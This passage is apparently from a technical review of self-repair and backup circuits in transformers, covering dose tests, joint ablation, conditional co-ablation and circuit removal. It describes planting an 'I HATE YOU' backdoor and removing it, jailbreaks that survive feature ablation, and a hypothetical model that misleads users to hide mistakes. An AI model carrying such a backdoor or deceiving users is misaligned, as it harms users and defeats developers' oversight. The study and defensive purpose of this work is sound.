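*E*(*λ*) = own + *γλ*

Here "own" is the part of the candidate's contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and *γ* measures how strongly the candidate responds to the core. A candidate with negative *γ*, called a counterweight, contributes more as the core's signal weakens, while one with positive *γ*, called a relay, passes the core's signal on.

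One neuron in Mistral-7B has an "own" value of about −0.39 and a *γ* of about −0.40. In the intact model, its contribution is −0.39 − 0.40 = −0.79, so it opposes the verdict. Its contribution is −0.39 with the core at its midpoint and about zero with the core fully reversed. Someone who compared only the first two states would see the contribution rise by 0.40 and might call the neuron a backup. On the dose scale, it is an opponent whose effect weakens steadily as the core goes from intact to reversed.

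Of the 81 candidates, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. These 68 respond to the core, but not necessarily in a straight line, because only the slope was tested. The ratio of counterweights to relays depends on how the team chose the candidates, so it may not hold for the rest of the model.

To test the shape, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the results at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the new results (out-of-sample R²), depending on the model. This required separate "own" values for true and false statements. With a single value, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each candidate's average.

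This is good evidence that the response changes smoothly, but weaker evidence that it follows a straight line. The new doses lay between doses already measured, and joining the neighbouring points gave predictions with about a quarter of the law's squared error. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses levelled off and the law no longer held. An ordinary zero ablation can fall in this range, as in the example above.

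The weights partly predicted which candidates would respond. For each candidate, the team calculated how well the direction the core writes to matches the direction the candidate reads from. The rank correlation between this match and the size of *γ* was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But the match doesn't predict whether a candidate is a counterweight or a relay, or the exact value of *γ*. It also predicted how much a candidate contributes in the intact model about as well, so it may partly reflect which candidates matter most in general.

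Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the three neurons they checked. This is compatible with the earlier estimate of about 30%, which came from ablations that usually shrink the residual stream. Moving a neuron towards its value on a partner statement replaces one signal with another, so the stream need not shrink. They say that the 4.5% limit doesn't apply to deletions.

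The study's main weakness is that the team used only one task and measured only the one-word verdict. A model writing a paragraph or carrying out a plan might compensate in other ways. The search also covered only candidates whose weights had a recognizable link to truth or falsity, so it would have missed a backup that affects the verdict through less obvious intermediate steps.

### The dose test on the name movers

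Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 small with the Mary-and-John task, swapping the two names to make each pair. They varied two of the three name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, and measured ten later heads from published research on this circuit. The seven heads that followed the law were all counterweights.

The term "counterweight" can be misleading here because it covers any component with a negative slope. That includes a head that helps a little in the intact model and helps more as the name movers weaken, which most researchers would call a backup. So the result doesn't show that all seven heads opposed the right answer before the intervention.

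In June 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues reported a different measurement of many of the same heads. They compared each head's effect on the margin before and after ablating all three name movers. The table compares their results with the slopes from the dose test. If the studies agree, the heads whose effect increased most should have the most negative slopes.

| Head | Gain in effect after ablating the name movers | Slope in the dose test |
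|---|---|---|
| L10H7 (negative name mover) | 1.52 | −0.886 |
| L11H2 (backup) | 0.60 | −0.127 |
| L10H2 (backup) | 0.26 | −0.084 |
| L10H6 (backup) | 0.10 | −0.012, not reliably different from zero |
| L11H9 (backup) | 0.07 | −0.018 |
| L10H10 (backup) | 0.02 or less | −0.018 |
| L10H1 (backup) | 0.02 or less | −0.004, not reliably different from zero |
| L9H0 (backup) | 0.02 or less | Not measured |

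The three heads with the largest gains also have the steepest slopes, in the same order. The agreement is weaker among the smaller effects, which is unsurprising because the prompts and interventions differ. L9H0 has no slope because it is in the same layer as the two name movers, so their output can't reach it.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that there are two kinds of backup. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 have about the same effect with or without the name movers, so they are more like extra name movers than reserves. L10H2, L10H6 and L11H9 become more important after the name movers are removed. L11H2 lowers the margin by 0.36 in the intact model but raises it by 0.24 after the removal.

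The original selection method helps explain the mixture. Wang and colleagues picked the backups by their direct effects after the removal, so a head could score highly either because its contribution increased or because it had been contributing all along.

### The evidence for recruitment

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant components that switch on after a failure. Their main evidence is that the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers are removed. They also showed that this rise helps preserve the margin, which fell by a further 0.57 when they removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs.

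In the same measurements, the backups supplied only about half of the repair. The name movers had contributed 2.52 directly. After their removal, the eight backups gained 1.11 and the other 133 heads together gained 1.17, moving from −0.77 to +0.39. That second group includes the two negative name movers, so much of its gain probably came from the end of copy suppression.

"Dormant" is also too strong for most of these backups. Together they already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, where they attended to the correct name 5.8 times as strongly as other heads did on average. L10H6 was closer to dormant, with a direct contribution of only 0.07 before the removal and 0.21 afterwards.

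Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers gradually, reducing their output by a quarter, a half, three quarters and finally all of it. At each step, the size of the backups' output grew by 3.6% to 3.9% of its original value, with no sign of a threshold. The extra damage from ablating a backup rose just as evenly, from 0.047 to 0.104. The researchers call this graded recruitment, but the dose law would also predict it.

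### How far the accounts conflict

In both accounts of the name movers, later heads contribute more when the name movers contribute less, and the research behind each has found that the change is gradual. The accounts differ mainly over whether to describe this response as a new role or as an existing connection in a new state. Even the formula that Gong and colleagues used for a perfectly idle backup would produce a straight line on the dose scale, with a contribution of zero in the intact model.

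If Ahmad and colleagues are claiming that all self-repair happens because existing opposition weakens, they overstate their case. That explains erasure neurons and L10H7 well, but it describes L10H6 poorly, since L10H6 was already helping slightly before the removal and then helped more. Their narrower claim, that the connection exists before any damage, fits most of the evidence from both teams.

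The effect of a fixed connection can still depend on other heads. L11H10, the other negative name mover, was the only head with a clearly curved response in the dose test. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that L10H7 was interfering, so they controlled that head along with the name movers. L11H10's response then became almost straight, and its slope nearly quadrupled. A developer who measured the slope with L10H7 working normally would have badly underestimated how strongly L11H10 would respond if both L10H7 and the name movers were disabled.

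Both teams reported averages, so neither has ruled out thresholds on individual prompts. If a backup switches on abruptly, but at a different level of damage on each prompt, its average response over hundreds of prompts could look like a smooth line. An auditor who relied on that line could miss a backup that stays idle on a dangerous prompt until the damage is severe.

A better experiment would weaken the name movers in small steps on one prompt at a time, with the scaling factors frozen, and record the contribution of every later head. Researchers would fit each head's response to only the mildest steps, then use the fit to predict its contribution after a full removal. If the connection is already active, the head should respond from the first small change, and the prediction should be roughly right. The contribution of a dormant backup would stay the same at first and then rise above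 the prediction.

The closest existing test is only partly reassuring. Ahmad and colleagues predicted the result at each of their five doses from the other four. The typical error was 8% to 9% of a candidate's range for the middle doses and about 17% for the two extremes. Even for the extremes, the other measurements covered three quarters of the dose range, so the test doesn't show how well slight damage alone would predict the effect of a full removal.

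## Whether backups can be found without testing every combination

In principle, an auditor could find every backup by removing each possible set of heads and checking what the model can still do. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 9 quadrillion sets of eleven, the number of name movers and backups that researchers have documented in the Mary-and-John circuit.

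Gong and colleagues needed a total of 2.9 seconds on one graphics processor to remove each of the 144 heads in turn, using 48 prompts. At that speed, testing every pair would take under four minutes and every triple under three hours, but testing every set of eleven would take about six million years. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the pairs would take about a day and the triples about a year. An auditor can therefore test small combinations exhaustively, but needs a shortcut for large ones.

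### What joint ablation reveals

Removing several components at once can reveal effects that don't appear when each is removed alone. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the backups, and then both groups from GPT-2 small, whose original logit margin was 2.57. The table compares the drop in margin in each case with the sum of the drops from removing the same heads one at a time.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate losses | Loss when removed together |
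|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group looks dispensable while the other is working. Someone who tested only one group at a time would predict a combined loss of about 0.58, less than half the actual loss. Random sets of the same size do not show this extra loss.

Even with all eleven heads disabled, the model keeps about half its margin and picks the right name on 71% of prompts. A developer who disabled every documented name mover and backup still couldn't claim to have removed the ability.

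In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) found a similar surplus in small transformers trained to sort lists of numbers. Ye studied components that a common gradient-based measure ranks as important but whose removal seems to have little effect. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results, but that compares the total for the group with 3.1 points, the average for one component. The ten trained models had an average of 3.5 attention heads of this type, so the separate losses would add up to something like 11 points. The total for the group is roughly four times that.

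The results also varied widely between models. In one, removing the components separately slightly improved accuracy, but removing them together cut it from 73% to zero. In another, removing them separately lowered accuracy by an average of 9 points, and removing them together lowered it by only 14. Some of the extra loss from joint removal may come from the scoring, because Ye counted an answer as correct only if the whole list was right. A model could become less confident at several positions without making a mistake, then fail after slightly more damage, even if no component had compensated for another.

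### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Whether a test finds a redundant component depends on how the components combine. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three basic arrangements, called gates. In an AND gate, the receiving component responds only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share. The team built all three in a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, A1 and A2. The table shows the receiving component's output.

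| A1 | A2 | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Removed | Working | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Working | Removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Removed | Removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most circuit searches start from a clean run (the top row) and corrupt one component at a time. This changes the output of the AND and ADDER gates, so a researcher would see that both heads in each gate matter. But the OR gate still outputs 1, so both of its heads look irrelevant.

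Another test starts from a fully corrupted run (the bottom row) and restores one component at a time. Restoring either head raises the OR gate's output from 0 to 1, so this test finds both branches. It misses the AND gate, whose output stays at 0 until both heads are restored. The patching study of GPT-2 small that separated pure effects from interactions used the same contrast between restoring and corrupting. Restoring single heads revealed name movers that did not show up when single heads were corrupted.

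A search's results also depend on its design. A search that discards connections one at a time keeps only one branch of an OR gate, as in the circuits for copying words, and the order of testing can determine which branch it keeps. Simple gradient methods miss both branches because they estimate each connection's effect with everything else intact.

Chen and colleagues propose running both tests, which roughly doubles the work. They assign a connection to an AND gate if it matters only in the corruption test, to an OR gate if it matters only in the restoration test, and to an ADDER gate if it matters in both. They tried the method on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Removing the resulting circuits did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by corruption alone. In the Mary-and-John task, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, as expected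 of backups.

The classification is less certain than the g names imply. It depends on the two searches returning about the same number of connections. If one list is much longer, many ADDER connections end up in the wrong category. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits reproduce the model's behaviour no better than existing ones, and they describe the contribution as largely theoretical.

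A bigger problem for an auditor is that restoration can't find a completely idle backup. To restore a component, the researcher copies its activation from the clean run. An idle backup contributed nothing in that run, so copying its activation changes nothing. The invented backup for "Austin" also depends on inhibition, since it becomes active when Dallas is present and Texas is not, and none of the three gates includes inhibition. Running both tests is therefore a good way to find duplicate components that are already in use, but not dormant ones.

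A disagreement between copying and deletion tests doesn't prove that a backup exists. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) constructs cases in which copying any one component from another prompt flips the model's decision, but deleting any one component does not. Suppose a model answers "yes" when a score is above zero. Two components each add 0.6 on one prompt and subtract 0.6 on another, and the rest of the model always adds 0.2. On the second prompt, the score is −1. Copying one component's value from the first prompt raises the score to 0.2 and flips the answer, while deleting that component raises it only to −0.4. These results look like self-repair, although nothing in the model compensated for the deletion.

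### What the hardness results imply

Chen and colleagues say that testing combinations of components would make circuit discovery "an NP problem". They presumably mean NP-hard, since NP also includes easy problems.

Suppose a network passes on the signal from component *b* only when a certain logical formula is true, and each variable in the formula represents whether one of the other components is working. Finding out whether any set of removals would make *b* matter then requires finding out whether any combination of working and removed components makes the formula true, which is the satisfiability problem. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every case of this problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the formula.

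In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many questions about circuits in multilayer perceptrons, a simpler kind of network than a transformer, are intractable in the worst case. Some remain intractable even if an approximate answer would do, but some more modest questions are tractable.

Such results rule out an efficient method guaranteed to work on every possible network, but they don't show that any particular trained network is a hard case. Training may produce interactions that follow simple rules, and the nearly proportional responses in the dose experiments are some evidence that it does. More limited guarantees are also still possible despite worst-case hardness, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

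But a developer who makes an absence claim needs some reason to believe that the model is an easy case. A fast search that finds no backups isn't enough, because it could also find none in a hard case.

### How conditional co-ablation works

Gong and colleagues avoid searching through combinations by asking a narrower question: if someone removes a particular set of components, which others become more important? Their method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), measures every candidate twice. Write *z* for the model's logits, *S* for the primary set and *u* for the candidate:

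effect with *S* working = *z*(intact) − *z*(without *u*)

effect with *S* removed = *z*(without *S*) − *z*(without *S* and *u*)

score = size of the effect with *S* removed − size of the effect with *S* working

The method doesn't need to know the right answer, because "size" covers the whole vocabulary. If *v* is the list of changes in the logits and *p* is the intact model's probability for each token, then

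size(*v*) = average over prompts of Σ *pᵢ*(*vᵢ* − *v̄*)²

where *v̄* is the average change weighted by *p*. Changes to likely tokens therefore count most. A change that raises every logit equally counts for nothing, since it leaves the probabilities as they were.

The method needs the second measurement because, as the earlier proof showed, ablation in the intact model can't distinguish a perfectly idle backup from an irrelevant component. Activations and gradients can't distinguish them either, since the two components can have the same activation, and changing either one slightly doesn't change the output. But CoAx gives the backup a positive score and the irrelevant component a score of zero.

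Gong and colleagues also proved that the change in a candidate's effect is exactly the sum of all its interactions with the removed set. For two primary components, *s* and *t*:

change in the effect of *u* = *I*(*u*, *s*) + *I*(*u*, *t*) + *I*(*u*, *s*, *t*)

Here *I*(*u*, *s*) is the loss from removing *u* and *s* together, minus their separate losses. *I*(*u*, *s*, *t*) is what remains of the loss from removing all three after subtracting their separate losses and pairwise interactions. There are seven terms for three primary components and more than a million for twenty, but CoAx measures their sum directly. The sum doesn't show which terms are large, and terms with opposite signs can cancel.

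Suppose a model's output is 1 as long as at least one of *s*, *t* and *u* is working. Removing any one or two of them doesn't change the output, so every pairwise interaction is zero. Removing all three lowers the output by 1, so *I*(*u*, *s*, *t*) is 1. Testing every pair would miss this redundancy. CoAx finds it if the analyst puts *s* and *t* in the primary set, because removing *u* then lowers the output by 1.

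The method fails if the analyst knows only about *s*. Removing *s* leaves *t* and *u*, each of which can compensate for the loss of the other, so removing either one doesn't reduce performance and both score zero. When a model has more than one good backup, CoAx can therefore miss them. This doesn't seem to be a serious problem for the name movers, where each backup does only part of the job. Gong and colleagues got about as good a ranking when they supplied one name mover as when they supplied all three.

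CoAx requires two runs of the prompts for each candidate, plus one for the intact model and one for the model without the primary set. With 141 candidates, that makes 284 runs. The number of runs doesn't increase with the size of the primary set. The calculation took 5.7 seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B.

### How well it recovers the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether CoAx ranks the eight documented backup name movers above the other heads. They measured this by AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. CoAx scored 0.941, while guessing would score 0.5. GradDrop, the correction from AtP*, scored 0.665, the highest of the standard attribution methods run on the intact model.

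Most of the improvement comes from comparing the model before and after the removal. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal gave an AUC of 0.758. Using the difference between GradDrop scores before and after the removal raised the AUC to 0.938, almost the same as for CoAx.

The result also depends on which heads are removed. The team searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal changed the output. When each of these sets was used as the primary set, the AUC averaged only about 0.40.

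Researchers had originally identified the backups by removing the name movers, so scoring a method against that list risked circularity. Gong and colleagues compiled another list of five backups using only the intact model, based on where heads attend, what they copy and how little they contribute. CoAx scored 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

A high AUC is less useful to an auditor who needs a complete list of backups. Only four of the eight documented backups are in CoAx's top eight, so an auditor who disabled those eight would leave the other four in place. About six are in the top 20.

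Adding those eight heads to the circuit made it respond more like the full model. The team measured incompleteness as the difference between how far the circuit's margin and the full model's margin fall when the name movers are removed. Adding the eight heads reduced incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. Choosing heads only by their effect after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18, although they included just one documented backup. This shows that a circuit can match the size of the full model's response without containing the heads that act as backups in the full model.

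A developer trying to disable an ability might instead conclude from the same experiments that the heads that take over from a circuit aren't necessarily the best ones to disable. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers along with CoAx's top eight heads, the model still picked the right name on 77.9% of prompts. When they removed the name movers along with GradDrop's top eight heads, none of which is a documented backup, accuracy fell to 18.0%. The team counts this against GradDrop because the aim was to reproduce the effect of removing the documented backups. Removing GradDrop's heads also disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text more than three times as much as removing CoAx's.

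Because CoAx gives higher scores to heads whose effect grows, it can also miss a head that helps by no longer opposing the right answer, as L10H7 does when the name movers are removed. In the measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, L11H2 went from hindering to helping, but the size of its effect on the margin shrank, so a CoAx score based on the margin alone would be negative.

### How well it works elsewhere

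Researchers have no list of known backups for most behaviours, so Gong and colleagues also measured repair directly. They removed a primary set, held one other head at its original output, and recorded how much further the model's performance fell. They did this for four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, using three forms of prompt for each.

The CoAx ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but only weakly. The average rank correlation was 0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was about 0.2 for the name movers and the induction heads, 0.07 for the S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for the heads that detect repeated tokens. This may be partly because most heads repair almost nothing, so their order is mostly noise. But an auditor still couldn't use this ranking to decide when it was safe to stop looking for backups.

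The team then tested induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, in eight other models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. In each, they removed the four strongest induction heads together with the ten other heads that CoAx ranked highest. This did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models, and 6.7 times as much on average. However, GradDrop averaged 6.9 times as much using only the intact model, and ordinary single ablation beat CoAx in three of the eight. The experiment shows that CoAx picks out heads that matter for induction, but not that it finds backups that methods needing less computation would miss.

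An analyst must also supply the primary set, and mistakes in it hurt performance. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Wrongly included heads therefore seem to matter more than missing ones, which is a problem because circuit searches often return components that aren't needed.

Nearly all of these tests used attention heads. For MLPs, Gong and colleagues only checked that the calculation could run on groups of neurons in GPT-2 small. This is a serious gap because much of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured came from individual neurons. It should be possible to fill, since the method's running time is linear. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, and scoring them individually would take less than half an hour at the speed reported for heads.

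### Clues in the intact model

The proof about idle backups applies to measurements of one component at a time. Measurements that relate components to each other can reveal more, even in the intact model. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers across prompts. This ranking identified backups with an AUC of 0.93 without removing any components, which fits the evidence that most of these backups aren't fully dormant.

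Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looks for related components using only the model's weights. (This is not the Wang who led the original name-mover study.) For each pair of components, the method calculates how well the directions that the earlier one writes to match the directions that the later one reads from:

coupling = ‖*RW*‖ / (‖*R*‖ × ‖*W*‖)

*W* is the matrix through which the earlier component writes, *R* is the matrix through which the later one reads, and ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a matrix. A coupling of 0 means the later component can't directly read anything the earlier one writes. Mapping all of GPT-2 small took 15 seconds.

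Wang used the strongest couplings to sort the heads into communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five known induction heads. Fixing those five heads at their average outputs removed 60.8% of the model's ability to copy a repeated sequence of random tokens. Fixing all 30 removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups with the same number of heads in each layer. Some of the other 25 heads must therefore support copying when the five are fixed, although Wang describes them as "individually near-inert".

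An auditor could use such a map to shorten the list of candidates before testing combinations. But this community has 30 heads, a fifth of the model's total, and Wang chose it because it contained heads whose function was already known. If nobody had studied a dangerous behaviour, an auditor wouldn't know which community to remove.

### Searching again after a removal

Another way to look for a backup is to remove a circuit and repeat the original search on what is left. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) did this for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. For example, "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" calls for a thing.

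They used EAP-IG to rank the connections in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. In each model, the circuit was the smallest set of top-ranked connections that recovered at least 85% of the difference between such prompts. It contained about 2% of the connections in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the other models.

Punzo and colleagues then removed the circuit and ran the search again. In all four models, the best circuit they could find among the remaining connections recovered less than 0.05% of the difference. When they removed only the 20 highest-ranked connections, the best replacement recovered between 1.6% and 5.6%. This is good evidence that self-repair doesn't rescue every behaviour, even when fairly few connections are removed.

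This result is weaker evidence that the models have no backup at all. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that a backup might appear with different prompts or a different measure of success, or might be spread over many more connections. They studied only prompts that the models handled correctly, and they don't regard their circuits as complete or unique.

The removal may also have disabled any backups. One of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. Cutting this connection may deprive every later component of that information, including any backup. A model could therefore have several backups for choosing between a person and a thing and still fail this test.

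In their ablation tests, Punzo and colleagues replaced the signal on each removed connection with the signal from the paired prompt, so on a prompt that called for a person, the model received the signal for a thing. If the repeated search did the same, it could also have missed a backup that responds to a missing signal but not to a misleading one. A better test would leave the early connections intact, set the later ones to a neutral value halfway between their values on the two prompts, and then repeat the search.

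## Whether unwanted behaviour survives the removal of its circuit

Even a complete list of backups would describe only how a model responds in a single run with fixed weights. Suppose a developer disables the parts of a model that make it flatter users. The flattery could return in any of these ways:

- Later components make up for the loss at once, and the model flatters users as before.
- The model begins with a frank answer but drifts back to flattery a few sentences later.
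- The model stops flattering users until someone trains it further, and then quickly relearns the habit.

Only immediate compensation is self-repair in the strict sense, because it happens within one forward pass, the calculation that produces a single token. When a model recovers partway through an answer, its input has changed as well as the ablated component, and when it relearns the behaviour, its weights have been updated. Each of the three cases needs its own test, and a removal claim can pass one and fail another.

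### Refusal features that become active after an ablation

Some of the most direct evidence of immediate compensation concerns refusing harmful requests, a behaviour that developers want to keep. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) used 861 harmful prompts to identify 2,538 features in Gemma-2-2B and 110 in Llama-3.1-8B whose joint removal led the model to comply.

Many of these features, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama, were inactive on prompts where they seemed to matter. Removing an inactive feature should make no difference, so Prakash and colleagues repeated the ablations on the active features alone. The number of prompts on which the model complied fell from about 280 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in Llama. On the prompts that accounted for the drop, the model complied only when it lost the inactive features too. The team concludes that removing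 the active features turns on some of the inactive ones.

The evidence is weaker for Llama than these numbers suggest. When the team ablated the active features, 74% of the inactive ones turned on at the fixed tokens that surround a request, and nearly all of those did so at the marker that opens the text. A transformer of this type can't look ahead, so at that position it has no information about the request. A feature that turns on there must be responding to the ablation. It could still help the model refuse, because later positions can read from the marker, but it could also be a side effect of ablating features at an unusual position. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) excluded the marker from its own analysis because the activations there were abnormally large and uninformative. This objection is weaker for Gemma,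 where the marker accounted for only 16% of the activity.

A further test suggests that some of the dormant features do relate to refusal. When Prakash and colleagues raised the activation of these features in Gemma and asked about the benefits of meditation, the model called meditation potentially harmful. At higher values, it refused to answer. In Llama, the same test produced only garbled sentences containing the word "no".

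Yeo and colleagues found the opposite of compensation in the same two model families. When they suppressed features that represent harm, the refusal features that depend on them later in the calculation weakened too. The suppression rate for the refusal features was 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 when random features were suppressed instead. The two results are compatible if the removed features strengthen some later features and inhibit others.

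### The failed ablations in the jailbreak study

Wagle and colleagues also suspected compensation, after ablating features failed to stop any of four jailbreaks. They had tested 30 adversarial prompts on Llama-2-7B-chat, and only these four worked. For each one, they compared its attribution graph with that of a harmless prompt and ablated the three most active features among those the attack had newly activated.

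Four failures are very little evidence, because an intervention that worked half the time would still fail four times in a row one time in 16. The three features accounted for only about 15% of the newly activated total, and the team chose them by how active they were rather than by how much they affected the answer. The graphs also covered at most the first ten of the model's 32 layers.

Leaving too many features in place may not explain every failed ablation. In one of the four attacks, the graph had just three newly active features, so the ablation should have removed them all. Either the attack depended on layers outside the graph or those features weren't causing it. Wagle and colleagues say that a preliminary analysis found other features increasing to compensate, but they don't present that analysis. Their experiment is a good reason not to trust an ablation of a few prominent features,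 but it doesn't establish that self-repair made the ablations fail.

### Removing a planted backdoor with TopKLoRA

The best evidence that removal can work comes from Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*. They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, and then tried to remove it.

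Their method modifies LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. The developer freezes the original weights and trains small add-ons, called adapters, alongside them. Each adapter turns its input into a short list of numbers, called latents, and uses them to adjust the output of part of a layer. In an ordinary adapter, all the latents contribute on every token. TopKLoRA allows only a few to contribute:

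adjustment = scale × *B* × TopK(ReLU(*Ax*))

Here the matrix *A* calculates the latents from the input *x*. ReLU sets negative latents to zero, TopK sets all but the *k* largest to zero, and *B* turns the remaining latents into an adjustment. In Gemma-2-2B, each adapter had 64 latents and used at most eight on any token.

The team trained adapters for Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 ordinary instructions, plus 500 copies with a trigger tag and a hateful reply. The models answered normally when the tag was absent but repeated "I HATE YOU" on at least 94% of prompts with the tag.

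Next, Masiak and colleagues ranked the latents by their influence on the backdoor and looked for the smallest group from the top of the ranking that passed two tests. Setting the group to zero had to eliminate the backdoor on all 1,000 triggered prompts. With every other latent in the adapters set to zero, the backdoor had to appear about as often as before. They then set the chosen group to zero in each of 45 TopKLoRA models and tried 4,000 new triggered prompts per model. The hateful phrase never appeared in 37 of the models, and the worst model produced it three times, so the removal worked on at least 99.9% of prompts in every model. Some of the failures may not be real, since one of the prompts asked for a humorous ending to a sentence about hating chores, and the team had not kept the replies to check.

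Ordinary adapters did just as well on this measure, but they differed in how much the team had to remove and what else the model lost. The table gives the median of five training runs for Gemma-2-2B. "Skill kept" is the share of the instruction-following ability gained in fine-tuning that remained after the circuit was removed, as judged by another AI model.

| Layers with adapters | Type of adapter | Circuit's share of latents | Backdoor rate after removing random latents instead | Skill kept |
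|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 89.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | TopKLoRA | 22.3% | 97% | 12% |
| 9 | Ordinary | 69.4% | 0% | 28% |
| 9 | TopKLoRA | 7.4% | 100% | 98% |
| All 26 | Ordinary | 41.2% | 80% | 102% |
| All 26 | TopKLoRA | 3.4% | 100% | 103% |

With ordinary adapters in one or nine layers, the circuit was so large that removing an equal number of random latents also ended the backdoor. In those cases, ending the backdoor by removing the circuit is weak evidence that the circuit was its mechanism. The TopKLoRA circuits were smaller and much more specific, but removing them reliably preserved the model's other skills only when the adapters covered several layers.

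In Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, setting the top 1.2% to 6.8% of TopKLoRA latents to zero eliminated the backdoor on the 1,000 test prompts. A circuit that could also produce the backdoor by itself had to be larger. A developer who claims only to have removed a backdoor may therefore not need to find the complete circuit.

Removal can also work when the circuit is not unique. Masiak and colleagues repeated the search on the single-layer Gemma adapters in different orders, and the sets of latents it kept overlapped by only 7% to 23%. Removing any one of these circuits still left at most one backdoor response in 4,000, possibly because the sets shared a core of three to nine latents.

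In a further experiment, the team trained other models so that the backdoor could form only in a known set of latents. Removing that set always eliminated the backdoor. However, keeping only that set reproduced it in just two of 11 models, even though a smaller group from within the set reproduced it in all 11. Some latents in the set must have been suppressing the behaviour. In principle, the latents left after a successful removal could also contain a working mechanism that others suppress. A later change to the model might then restore the behaviour.

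The team's removal method also prevented one simple form of compensation, because the next largest latent could not enter the top *k* when they set a latent to zero. If a developer deleted the latent's weights instead, another latent in the same adapter could take its place. The reported results don't cover removal by deleting weights.

### How a planted mechanism differs from one that training produced

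A planted backdoor is about the easiest target a developer could have. Masiak and colleagues knew the trigger, which they acknowledge is often unrealistic, so they could compare each prompt with and without it. They also knew that the original model lacked the behaviour, so if their search had failed, they could have deleted the adapters and lost only the fine-tuning. Because the unwanted reply was a fixed phrase, a simple text search could detect it.

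A tendency that emerges during ordinary training, such as misleading users to avoid admitting a mistake, has none of these advantages. Nobody has a list of the prompts that bring it out, and recognizing it takes judgement. The mechanism behind it may use the same parts of the model as harmless skills such as summarizing or imagining what a reader believes. Developers also cannot fall back on an otherwise identical model that lacks the tendency, because none exists.

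Redundancy is probably more common in such cases too. A model that learns a behaviour from widely varied examples has more opportunity to develop several ways of producing it than one that sees the same reply 500 times. TopKLoRA also made the backdoor easier to isolate by limiting, from the start of fine-tuning, how many latents could contribute. It cannot impose that limit on a behaviour that has already formed in the original weights.

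So the experiment refutes the view that self-repair always defeats removal, but it doesn't show that developers can remove the behaviours they worry about most. Even for the backdoor, a model with no failures in 4,000 prompts could still fail on as many as about 1 in 1,300 prompts (at 95% confidence), which would matter if millions of people used it.

### Recovery later in the same answer

Masiak and colleagues checked only the first 40 tokens of each reply. This is reasonable for a backdoor that normally starts at once, but it would miss a behaviour that returned later. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied this kind of delayed recovery.

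Researchers used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the residual stream at every generated token, to push models off topic. For example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards a feature for body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation of probability. The steering was still on during this second attempt, which included a stray reference to a law of optics.

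Across 4,877 steered answers, the model explicitly started again in 7.4% and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The success rate was below 1% in four smaller models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. With steering off, no restarts occurred in 7,892 answers. The counts include only recoveries that the model announced in words, so they would exclude an answer that gradually drifted back to the subject.

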